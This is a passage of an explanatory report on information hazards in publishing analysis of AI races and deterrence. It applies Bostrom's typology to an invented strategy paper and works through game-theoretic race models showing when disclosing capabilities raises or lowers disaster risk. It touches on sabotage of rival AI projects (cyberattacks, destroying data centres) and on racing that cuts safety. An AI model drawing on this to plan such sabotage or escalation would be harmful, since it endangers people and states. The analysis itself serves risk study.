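# Information hazards in publishing analysis of AI races and deterrence

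## What is an information hazard, and how could a strategy paper be one?

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Standard examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal virus and the blueprint for a thermonuclear bomb. Writing about strategy can carry the same kind of risk. This has become a practical worry for people who study the competition between states and companies to build advanced artificial intelligence, because much of their work is free online and governments on every side can read it.

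Suppose an analyst in the leading country works out that a trailing country could catch up far sooner than most people think. If she publishes, her own government may take precautions, other analysts may find a mistake in her work, and the two countries may see a reason to talk. The trailing government may also learn from her what it could do. If she stays silent, that government may work it out anyway, and nobody else will have been warned. She has to choose without knowing which of these readers will act, and she cannot undo publication.

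### Three kinds of analysis

Analysts run into this problem most often with three subjects. One is the compute overhang, where "compute" means computing power. *Hardware overhang*, an entry by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone writes the software. Owners could then use that hardware to run AI, so many powerful systems would probably appear soon after the first. If the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive, powerful systems stay rare for a while.

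People use the term "compute overhang" loosely, though. *Taboo compute overhang*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that the writer's friends gave several different meanings when asked. The most common was that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. The writer thinks this concept is useless because very little hardware would be enough given arbitrarily good methods. The writer prefers to say that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, the long computations that produce a model from data. In this report, the term means a stock of affordable computing power that would allow a sudden jump in AI capability once someone chose to use it. An analyst of overhangs estimates how large the stock is, who controls it and how big the jump would be.

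Other analysts ask what the winner would gain. The strongest answer is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry adds that what counts as one depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. Analysts can study such an advantage without arguing for a race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give a decisive military advantage, and conclude that a race towards it would raise the risks of great-power war, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy.

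Finally, there are sabotage options, which are ways one state could slow or disable another's AI project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes options that escalate from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a deterrence regime on such options, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to a state's bid for AI dominance with sabotage. In the later *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM against critics.

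### Bostrom's definition and where it stops

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined it and catalogued the ways true information can do harm. His definition covers potential as well as actual dissemination, so a draft on an analyst's laptop can already be an information hazard if someone might leak it.

Bostrom's definition excludes false information because many of the harms it causes are obvious, and he wanted to draw attention to harms that people overlook.

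Bostrom also excluded cases where the harm comes from the act of saying something. A dictator who proclaims "Invade that country!" spreads information in a sense, but any harm that follows comes from the order, not from anyone learning a dangerous fact. Similarly, a president who announces a crash programme to build superintelligence does not create an information hazard in Bostrom's sense by the announcement itself, but a journalist who reveals a secret crash programme does. Strategy papers are mostly like the journalist's report, though the distinction is less clear when the author advises a government and foreign readers take the paper for a statement of policy.

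The third limit matters most for anyone deciding whether to publish. Bostrom did not try to work out how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of the same information. Calling a paper an information hazard therefore means that it carries a certain kind of risk. The label does not settle whether the author should withhold the paper, and for most papers with some risk the answer may well be no.

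An information hazard is a risk of harm, not a guarantee of it, though people who use the term often forget this. As the research group Convergence Analysis explains in a guide to the concept, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. When nobody can name a specific reason to expect harm, the group recommends the weaker phrase "potential information hazard", and it warns against applying the stronger label to, for example, all biological research. It also notes that information hazards can harm people other than those who learn the information, contrary to a popular misunderstanding. Some do harm the person who learns them (Bostrom's list includes film spoilers), but the hazards in AI strategy mostly affect people other than the reader.

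Whether information poses a risk also depends on whose point of view we take. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding, the arrest may be a good thing, in which case Bostrom would not count the possibility as a risk, but it is plainly a risk to the criminal. Rival states are in a somewhat similar position, except that neither is clearly in the right.

### How information gets across

Bostrom classified information hazards both by how the information is transferred and by its effect. He listed six modes of transfer.

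A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a pathogen's genome. The equivalent in a strategy paper would be the exact size of a country's chip stockpile or the particular site a project depends on.

An idea hazard is a general idea that can cause harm if it becomes known, even without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. Merely demonstrating that something is possible can have the same effect, because others then know that their effort to copy it won't be wasted. Much strategy writing consists of ideas this general, so removing every number and place name from a paper addresses only the data hazard.

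Attention hazard is harm from pointing people to a potent idea or fact that is already public. Bostrom explains that there are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary who wants the best one has to search through them. Anyone who publicly singles out a few as especially dangerous does part of that search for him, and the better defenders are at identifying their own worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. The fact that information is already on the internet is therefore a weaker defence for publicising it than it sounds.

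There is at least one documented case of warnings alerting an adversary to a weapon. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, quote an April 1999 message in which Ayman al-Zawahiri told a colleague that they had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing its worries. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites the same programme and adds an older case: when the Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that those powers thought the weapons useful and began to develop its own. Al-Zawahiri's message is unusually good evidence because he was writing privately to an associate and had no audience to impress. But it concerns a small group that had not thought of the weapons itself,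 and a large state with an intelligence service and its own AI researchers needs such hints less.

The other three modes have less to do with content. In a template hazard, the reader copies a pattern, such as a way of organising a firm. A paper describing in admiring detail how one country combined its laboratories, chip makers and army into a single organisation would be a template for another country. A signaling hazard arises when a statement reveals something about the person who makes it. Bostrom's main example is that serious scholars avoid some topics that attract cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves, and important work goes undone. In strategy, a statement more often reveals an intention. If a recently retired official publishes a plan for disabling foreign data centres, readers abroad will wonder which officials still in office agree with him.

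The last type, evocation hazard, comes from how information is presented. A vivid account can trigger mental processes that a dry account of the same event would not. For example, a short story about a rival's AI taking over and a table of estimated capabilities by quarter may contain the same forecast, but a minister will probably remember only the story.

### What the information does when it arrives

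Bostrom's second list sorts information hazards by effect and is much longer than the first. Much of it, including disappointment, embarrassment and distraction, has little to do with strategy, but six of the effects are relevant.

The most obvious kind of information hazard is enemy hazard, the harm that comes from an adversary growing stronger through what it learns. Bostrom argues that even producing such information is risky, because some of it will reach the enemy through spies, leaks and simple observation. A country that invents a weapon may face a copy of it in the next war. Bostrom suggests that a sensible military would take this into account when planning its research. For example, the United States depends unusually heavily on electronics, so it might do well to go slowly on electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics and whose existence would help its adversaries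 more than itself.

Bostrom then describes a country that would gain nothing by speeding up its weapons research, even if the new weapon favoured neither side. The country is far ahead and faces no serious threat. Suppose that secrets leak faster as the gap widens, so that it can never keep more than about one generation of weapons to itself. If it is at generation five and its rival is at four, then when it builds generation six, generation five leaks and the gap is one generation again. If it brings out a new generation every ten years, then after twenty years the two countries are at generations seven and six. If it does so every two years, they are at fifteen and fourteen. The lead is the same size, but any war between them may be far more destructive. Bostrom applies this to nuclear weapons. For a country utterly superior in conventional weapons, rushing to invent a fission bomb long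 before its enemies could have done so might be counterproductive, and so might rushing to build a fusion bomb from a secure lead in fission.

A second reason for delay is that there may be a limit to how much weapons can improve. If the hydrogen bomb is close to the best possible weapon of mass destruction for deterrence, then everyone eventually reaches that limit and the leader's advantage disappears. A leader who wants to stay ahead for as long as possible should then advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead.

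This argument depends on how discoveries leak. Bostrom grants that a leader could instead accept that every discovery will eventually leak, and stay a few steps ahead by steadily making new ones. That strategy works if leaks take a fixed time regardless of the size of the lead, but fails if they speed up as the lead grows. He offers no evidence about which is more common.

In the economic model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three AI labs race through the period of AI takeoff in 18 months. A common rule on how much research they do would stretch the period to 69 months. In an idealised variant, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, and the labs voluntarily slow to the coordinated pace because none can get ahead and each bears all the hazard that its own research adds. As with Bostrom's leader, leakage removes the reward for speed.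 In Gan's model, however, technical know-how leaks completely and immediately. A strategy paper that instead reveals to a rival how much it would gain by hurrying would not by itself remove that reward.

Commitment hazard is harm from information that weakens someone's ability to make a credible threat or promise. The harmful information can be the person's own knowledge. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can no longer judge when to swerve, so an opponent who sees the blindfold had better give way. The blindfolded driver would lose this advantage if he could see the road.

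Bostrom's military version builds on the strategist Thomas Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". A threat to launch a nuclear first strike is hard to believe because carrying it out would be ruinous for the side that made it. A threat to start a crisis that might get out of hand is less dangerous to carry out and therefore easier to believe, but it works only while nobody knows how the crisis would end. If research showed how the key actors would behave, the threat would stop working. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the other side need not even see the research. Suppose B learns only that A now knows how A would act in a crisis. B can reason that A would hesitate to threaten a crisis it knew would end in a nuclear launch, so if A does make the threat, A probably knows that the crisis would end without one. B then has less reason to yield. Bostrom thinks such considerations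 may have led the Cold War superpowers to keep their postures somewhat ambiguous.

A norm hazard arises when information threatens expectations that many people share, and it can cause harm even if no enemy exploits the information. For example, honesty benefits people when most others are honest, but puts them at a disadvantage when everyone takes bribes. True information about what others are doing can therefore move a society from little corruption to widespread corruption, and Bostrom notes that even questioning a norm may weaken it. AI developers who delay a release for safety tests do so partly because they believe their competitors test too, so an accurate report that the competitors have stopped could end the practice.

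An unveiling hazard arises when information could undermine an arrangement that works only behind a shared veil of ignorance. The standard example is insurance, where healthy people pay into a common fund because they do not know whether they will stay healthy. Two states that cannot tell which of them will be ahead in ten years have a similar reason to agree on limits that would protect the loser, and a convincing forecast of the winner would remove that reason. Bostrom also discusses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains in any single round by cheating, but both do better over time by cooperating. Players may cooperate as long as they do not know how many rounds there will be. If they learn that the tenth round is the last, both will cheat in it, because no later round remains in which to punish them. Knowing this, they have nothing to lose by cheating in the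 ninth, and so on back to the first. If a decisive strategic advantage would end the game between two states, a credible date for its arrival would let them identify the last round.

A recognition hazard arises when publication turns something people already know into common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that others know it, and so on. Bostrom's example is two gentlemen in a small room, one of whom breaks wind. Both know what has happened, and each may know that the other knows, but they can open a window and carry on as long as neither acknowledges it. Similarly, two governments may each know that the other has broken into its networks and find it convenient to say nothing. A detailed public report adds little to what either knows, but it may oblige both to respond.

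The sixth effect is development hazard, in which progress in a field creates capabilities that have bad consequences whoever holds them. Bostrom's example is the physics that led to Hiroshima, including basic research by people who had entered the field for the joy of discovery. He admits that the boundary with enemy hazard is vague. A finding is a development hazard if it makes severe accidents or widespread abuse more likely in anybody's hands, rather than strengthening a particular rival. Advanced AI that its makers cannot control would be a development hazard even in a world with only one country.

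### One paper, taken sentence by sentence

An invented example shows how the categories work together. An analyst in Country A, which leads in AI, has written six sentences about Country B.

A strategy paper might include the sentence "Country B could overtake Country A within a year." The sentence is an idea hazard if nobody had thought of this before, and an attention hazard if specialists had been saying it for months. Its effect is harder to classify. It may encourage leaders in B to try, which would be an enemy hazard from A's point of view. But it may also frighten leaders in A into cutting corners on safety, and that harm comes from what A has learned about its own position. The nearest label is unveiling hazard, since uncertainty about the gap had been restraining A. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a game-theoretic study, finds that rivals who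 discover they are close may race to the bottom on safety, while those who discover they are far apart compete less.

The sentence "B already owns enough chips and has only to pool them for a single training run" claims that B has a compute overhang. It is an idea hazard because it reveals the idea of pooling the chips, and it would also be a data hazard if it included chip counts. For A it is an enemy hazard. It may also be a development hazard, because any other country with scattered chips can follow the same advice, and a system built in a hurry may be dangerous to its owners.

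The sentence "Whichever country gets there first will dominate the other" claims that the winner will have a decisive strategic advantage. If both governments believe it, each has less reason to expect restraint from the other, which makes the sentence a norm hazard. It is also partly an unveiling hazard, because it implies that the competition has a last round. The word "dominate" adds an evocation hazard. "Gain a large military and economic lead" would be less of one, and perhaps more accurate.

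Suppose a strategy paper includes the sentence "B's programme has a weak point: it depends on one facility that B could not replace for months." Whether this is a data hazard or an attention hazard depends on how well known the facility is. B would call the sentence an enemy hazard because A's government learns of a target from it. A's planners would also call it an enemy hazard if they already knew of the weakness and hoped to use it, because B's government learns what to protect or duplicate. Lewis and colleagues offer a test from biology that is useful here. If the likely misusers are few and highly sophisticated, they have probably made the easy discoveries already or soon will, and the rest of the world gains from hearing about them. If the misusers are many and unskilled, most would not have made even an easy discovery on their own. A's intelligence service probably knows about the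 facility, but an extremist group with a grievance against B may not.

Suppose a strategy paper includes the sentence "Officials in A doubt that their leaders would ever order an attack on it." If A has been hinting that it might, the sentence is a clear commitment hazard, because the hint worked only while B was unsure whether A would attack. The hazard is greater if the analyst used to be one of those officials, since her career suggests that she is in a position to know.

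The sentence "Both governments already plan for such attacks, though neither admits it" contains nothing new to either government, so a simple test of novelty would classify it as harmless. It is still a recognition hazard, because it states publicly what neither government admits. It is also a norm hazard, because third countries learn from it that planning to attack AI facilities is normal for serious powers.

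Almost every sentence falls under more than one heading, and which headings apply depends on the reader. Counting the labels would not measure danger. The exercise gives the author a list of specific readers and reactions to consider, and helps her see which edits would help. Removing the facility's name, for example, would fix one sentence but not the other five.

### Claims that are false, and claims that come true

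The exercise assumed that all six sentences were true, but an analyst can rarely assume that. "Within a year" is an estimate, "will dominate" is a conjecture about a technology that nobody has built yet, and either may be wrong. A false sentence falls outside Bostrom's definition, but its readers will react to it just as they would if it were true.

The omission is reasonable in a catalogue of neglected harms, but strategy writing is full of claims that nobody can yet check, and false ones can influence what states do. Bostrom mentions in passing that many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Their fear was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but it was unfounded. Exaggeration is more common than outright error. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that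 popular writing often likens AI competition to the nuclear arms race, while scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a name for the competition as a whole, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon. The same scholars accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI. A writer who drops that distinction takes a claim that is true of one part of the competition and applies it to the whole.

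Bostrom's account of information cascades helps explain how such errors can spread among careful people. He imagines hundreds of drivers on their way to a music festival who reach a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs. Each driver has a two-in-three chance of remembering the way correctly. The first two turn right. The third remembers that the way is left, but decides that two other people are less likely to be wrong than he is, so he turns right too, as does everyone behind him. The chance that the first two are both wrong is one in nine, and if they are, the whole convoy gets lost. If thick fog had hidden the drivers from one another, each would have relied on memory alone, and about two thirds would have arrived. Analysts who can see one another's conclusions but not the evidence behind them are in the same position as the drivers, and a tenth paper that repeats a forecast may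 add no evidence to the first two.

Possible errors in research also affect the case for secrecy. Lewis and colleagues describe the 2013 discovery of an apparently new type of botulinum toxin. Its discoverers published their findings but withheld the genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against the toxin. Other laboratories later obtained and tested the organism, and their results contradicted the claims about antitoxins and about how different the sequence was. Withholding the sequence had guarded against a danger that was smaller than it seemed, and had made the mistake harder to find.

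A forecast can also affect whether it comes true. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true (Biggs, 2011, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*). His example was an imaginary bank run, in which a sound bank fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money.

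An AI forecast can work the same way. Suppose that the chance of A launching a crash programme this year is 20 per cent if nobody writes about it. An analyst publishes an estimate of 70 per cent. B's government reads it and starts its own crash programme as a precaution, A's government sees this and feels obliged to follow, and the chance rises to 70 per cent. The estimate was wrong when she wrote it but became right a few months later. If A goes ahead, people will credit her with foresight, and checking the forecast against events will not reveal that publishing it raised the chance. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. A warning that B is about to overtake A may spur A into measures that keep it ahead, or bring both to negotiate, and the analyst will look like an alarmist even though her estimate was correct when she made it.

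Bostrom comes close to this under norm hazard, where he mentions people who behave more honestly because they believe their society is honest. But the beliefs in his examples are accurate and help to keep things as they are. The bank rumour starts out false, so his definition doesn't cover it. A strategy author therefore has two questions to ask about a prediction: is it true on present evidence, and would it still be true if nobody read it? If a claim's truth depends on its readers, it is partly a proposal, and its author shares responsibility for what they do with it.

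### What Bostrom recommends

In his brief discussion of how to respond to information hazards, Bostrom first writes that in many cases it is best to proceed as though the hazard did not exist. The benefits of information may be so large that people produce too little of it even after accounting for every hazard, and ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater than those of knowledge.

If an information hazard needs a response, one alternative to secrecy is to put less effort into finding and spreading certain information, as people who dislike spoilers avoid reading reviews. A research group might leave a question about a rival's weak points off next year's agenda, so that it has no answer to keep secret.

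Sometimes information is dangerous because it is partial, and the remedy is to provide more. The analyst's first sentence might do less harm if the next one explained that the estimate assumes B can pool its chips without delays, which B has never done. Other hazards can be reduced by choosing a different format and context. Evocation hazard is the obvious candidate in strategy writing, since an author can reduce it by rewriting without cutting any content.

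Bostrom is warier of active restriction. He observes that policies limiting information have often served special interests, and he cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who held that openness makes a country stronger even in military terms. Bostrom leaves open which of two broader approaches to take. One is to decide more deliberately which fields of knowledge to promote and which to leave alone, involving outsiders because scholars are biased in favour of their own subjects. The other is to commit to free inquiry and accept the losses. He suggests that perhaps the strongest reason for the second approach is itself a kind of information hazard, called a norm hazard. Habits of truth-seeking and honest reporting are fragile, and making convenient exceptions may weaken them.

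Bostrom warns most directly against clumsy suppression, because it tends to advertise the secret. An adversary who notices someone trying to hide an idea learns that it is probably worth having. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues found the same pattern in biology, and stress that timing matters. A public quarrel over whether a finding should have been published shows bad actors which approaches the experts fear most, and it rewards researchers who enjoy notoriety. A strategy author who cuts a paragraph about a weak point from a first draft attracts no notice. If she cuts it after the paper has been online for a week, anyone who kept the earlier version can see which paragraph she thought dangerous.

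## Does showing rivals how close they are make a race more dangerous?

An analyst who publishes an estimate of how far Country B trails Country A discloses information about their capabilities. For more than a decade, game theorists have studied how such disclosures affect the safety of a race. They have found that disclosure can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending mainly on how much luck affects the outcome and how much each side minds losing.

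### One race, two models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; usually cited by its 2016 journal publication date) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, x, between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its performance is x − s, and the team with the best performance builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

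A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − η, where η is enmity, the amount the team loses when a rival wins instead. At η = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at η = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The maximum ability, μ, determines how much ability matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops every precaution gains one unit of performance. If μ is 3, two teams differ in ability by one unit on average, so a reckless team will often lose anyway. If μ is 0.5, recklessness can make up for any difference in ability.

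All of this assumes that being safer means being slower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports this in general terms, noting that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, and that countries may face a similar choice if they think others are not taking comparable measures. But the exact rate, one unit of speed for one unit of safety, is assumed only for convenience.

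Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, took over this set-up for two states. (Their working paper was *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.) In the older model the best performer wins for certain. In theirs a lead only improves the odds, and state 1 wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

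where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' performances. The number m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 per cent. As m grows without limit the better performer wins for certain, which brings back the older model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues link decisiveness to how well people understand the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much a little more effort would achieve. By 1942 the United States could forecast the remaining time to a bomb fairly accurately, so a lead was worth much more.

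### What each side does with what it knows

Both papers compare what happens when states know nobody's capability, not even their own (no information), when they know only their own (private information), and when they know everyone's (public information). The algebra is simplest for two states when m is very large, so that case comes first.

With no information, both states choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. If one state cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth ηs, so this raises its expected payoff by ηsε/μ. But the cut also makes the half of races it would have won anyway slightly riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(2η), so both states choose that level, or complete safety if it is above 1.

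When capabilities are private information, the stronger state wins, so a state of capability x wins with probability x/μ. Cutting its safety by ε therefore lowers its expected payoff by εx/μ, but also lets it overtake slightly stronger rivals. Suppose every state sets its safety in proportion to its capability, s = ax. Performance then rises by 1 − a for each unit of capability, so the cut overtakes rivals up to ε/(1 − a) more capable. This raises the state's expected payoff by ηax·ε/((1 − a)μ), which equals the loss when a = 1/(1 + η). Safety is therefore x/(1 + η), again capped at 1. Weak states take the biggest risks because they expect to lose otherwise.

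With public information, the leader's choice of safety depends on the gap between the two. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The laggard can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. The laggard therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − η)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/η. The leader chooses the smaller of 1 and Δ/η, the highest level of safety that gives the laggard no reason to overtake. At η = 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.9 can be completely safe, but one ahead by 0.09 runs a 90 per cent risk of disaster.

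Disclosure can therefore make some pairs of rivals safer and others more dangerous. Suppose μ is 3, η is 0.9, and the two capabilities are 2.5 and 2.4. If each state knows only its own capability, each thinks it is strong. Any state above 1.9 then takes no risks, so there is no danger. Publishing both figures reduces the leader's safety to 0.1/0.9, or about 11 per cent.

Now suppose the capabilities are 1.5 and 0.5. If these figures are not public, the stronger state does not know that it is well ahead, so it chooses a safety of 1.5/1.9 and runs a 21 per cent risk. Once both figures are public, it can see that the weaker state has no worthwhile way to catch up, and the risk falls to zero.

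### Averaging over all the pairs

To compare the situations as a whole we have to average over every pair of capabilities that chance might produce.

In the private case, when μ is at least 1 + η, the winner poses a risk only if its capability is below 1 + η. Since the winner is the stronger state, both states must be below that level, which happens with probability ((1 + η)/μ)². The winner's capability then averages two thirds of 1 + η, so its average safety is two thirds and its average risk is one third. Multiplying this risk by the probability gives a disaster risk of (1 + η)²/(3μ²).

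In the public case, the gap Δ between two states has probability density 2(μ − Δ)/μ². Multiplying this by the leader's risk, 1 − Δ/η, and integrating over gaps from 0 to η gives an expected risk of η/μ − η²/(3μ²), provided μ is at least η.

| μ | η | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| 2.5 | 0.9 | 0% | 19% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |
| 1.44 | 0.9 | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

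In the last row μ is below 1 + η, and the private risk comes from a different formula, 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + η)).

For μ = 3 and η = 0.9, publishing capabilities doubles the risk of disaster. For μ = 2 and η = 0.2, it lowers the risk slightly, even though the better performer always wins. High decisiveness alone therefore does not make openness dangerous. The rivals must also mind losing, or ability must matter a great deal.

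When μ is at least 1 + η, the exact condition follows from the two formulas. Public information is riskier than private if 3ημ is greater than (1 + η)² + η², or

μ > ((1 + η)² + η²) / (3η).

Emery-Xu and colleagues print this inequality with (1 + η) cubed, which must be a slip. With η = 0.9, the cube puts the threshold at 2.84, so private information should be riskier at μ = 2.5, but in the table public information is much riskier there. The square puts the threshold at 1.64. This is below 1 + η, so public information is riskier for every μ from 1.9 up. Below 1.9, the other private formula applies, and the two risks are equal at about μ = 1.44, as in the last row. With η = 0.2, the square puts the threshold at 2.47, which is why public information lowers the risk in the third row.

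Ability matters in this way because a risky winner in the private case requires two weak states, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ². Danger in the public case requires only two states that are close together, and the chance of that falls roughly as 1/μ. When μ is large, nearly all the remaining danger comes from strong rivals who know they are close.

Armstrong and colleagues called one section "The curse of too much information", but they also reported that public information can be safer than private information when both enmity and μ are low. They advised encouraging teams to share what they know in that situation, and to keep it secret when capability or enmity is higher. They added in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

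### When luck plays a part

Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that luck affects whether private or public information is riskier. In their main example, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, private information is riskier than public information when decisiveness (m) is below 6, and less risky above 6. When decisiveness is very low, neither is dangerous, because both states choose complete safety.

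The reason is easiest to see for two states that know they are equal. If one cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, which is worth mηsε/4. The extra risk lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, as before. The gain and loss are equal at s = 2/(mη). With η at 0.9, both states stay completely safe until m reaches about 2.2. Their safety falls to 37 per cent at m = 6 and 11 per cent at m = 20. So a moderate amount of luck removes most of the temptation to cut safety for the rivals whom disclosure makes most dangerous.

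Luck has less effect in the private case, where most of the danger comes from weak states. The winner is typically well ahead of the loser, so a small fall in m hardly changes any state's chances of winning, and states raise their safety only slowly. As m keeps falling, the public case eventually becomes the safer one.

The crossover at m = 6 is specific to this example. The example is also unusual, because the extra danger from openness appears above m = 6 and then fades. The last row of the table shows the two risks meeting again at about 49.5 per cent when m is very large. With μ at 3, the extra danger would not fade. Nobody has measured m for AI, and the authors suggest only a rough proxy, which is how confident people sound about what further research will achieve. They expect openness to help in the early, uncertain stages of a technology and to hurt near the end.

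In the model, a race in which states know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, is provably never riskier than one in which each state knows only its own. A state that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether cutting corners will help it, so it mostly refrains. This is hard to turn into advice, since a government can't easily be kept from knowing what its own laboratories can do. But the result is relevant to outside analysis, which often informs a state about itself. If an analyst shows Country B that it already has the chips for a large training run, B learns its own capability, and in the model that step alone never makes the race safer.

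These figures rest on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, which is doubtful for AI because a losing laboratory can also release something dangerous. When Emery-Xu and colleagues counted the loser's precautions too, risk rose in all three situations. Each state bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit, so it takes fewer precautions. With very large m and the values of their main example, weighting the winner's and loser's precautions equally raises the no-information risk from 20 to 56 per cent.

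The paper's historical evidence is thinner than its mathematics. It consists of four cases, sorted by whether the gap was large or small and whether capabilities were public or private. After the launch of Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was level or ahead, President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, revived a delayed satellite programme. Argentina and Brazil could probably build nuclear weapons but accept public inspection and don't race against states far ahead of them. South Africa built six nuclear devices in secret without setting off a race. In the missile race of the 1950s, the United States armed quickly because it wrongly believed it was far behind.

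These cases fit the model, but the authors chose them as illustrations. The Sputnik case is evidence that disclosure made the United States hurry, but weaker evidence that the country became careless, and the authors accept that the space race was less dangerous than many others. They use South Africa as an example of a small gap with a capable leader, which is odd because the country's most powerful opponents were the two superpowers.

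### From capabilities to strategy papers

Both models vary what states know about capabilities and assume that everyone already agrees on decisiveness and enmity. Neither models the publication of a strategy paper, which may change beliefs about decisiveness or enmity while leaving beliefs about capabilities alone. The argument below is therefore an inference from the equations, not a reported result.

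A paper might persuade both governments that the loser will fare far worse than they had thought, for example by claiming that the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the model this raises enmity, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute both to old hostility and to technology that would give the winner a great deal. With μ = 3 and very large m, raising enmity (η) from 0.2 to 0.9 increases the risk from 5 to 13 per cent if capabilities are private, and from 7 to 27 per cent if they are public. Convincing governments that the stakes are higher can therefore matter as much as disclosing the gap, and it only increases the risk, whereas disclosure can increase or reduce it.

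A paper may instead persuade both governments that a lead of a few months will settle the race, which raises their estimate of m. With η at 0.9, two states that know they are equal would choose 74 per cent safety if they believed m was 3, and 37 per cent if they believed it was 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress may add to the risk. They also point out that a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive, but they leave modelling this to future work.

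By the same arithmetic, a convincing argument that second place would be tolerable, or that early leads in AI tend not to last, would lower η or m and make both sides more careful. An author who believes either claim therefore has a safety reason to publish it, apart from academic credit.

A paper could also bring in a new competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the public case, with μ = 3 and η = 0.9, adding a third team raises the risk from 27 to 37 per cent.

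The models compare whole policies, averaged over every possible gap, whereas an analyst usually has an estimate of one particular gap. In the models, publishing is better if that gap is large, and silence is better if it is small and the race is decisive. But if analysts followed that rule, readers could notice that reassuring estimates were always published, and infer from silence about a pair of rivals that the pair was close.

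In an EA Forum post about their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues advise readers not to change their minds too much because of any one model, including theirs, and to check its assumptions against real races. This caution matters because another model gives a different result on a central point. Their article describes earlier work by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues, who modeled a race over time and found that when enmity is high, a larger gap between rivals makes the race more dangerous. If that is right, showing bitter rivals that they are far apart might not calm them.

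### Rivals who can respond

In both race models, all players choose once, at the same time, and none can reward a rival for slowing down. Information can therefore change the temptation to cut corners, but it cannot help players keep an agreement. Several models from 2025 and 2026 drop this restriction, and most of them give results more favorable to openness.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can continuously adjust how fast they develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. Both firms would like to keep pace with safety research, but each is tempted to run ahead. If a firm's progress becomes visible to its rival only after a delay, when it deploys a model it has been using internally, the firm can race throughout the delay and build a lasting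 lead before the rival reacts.

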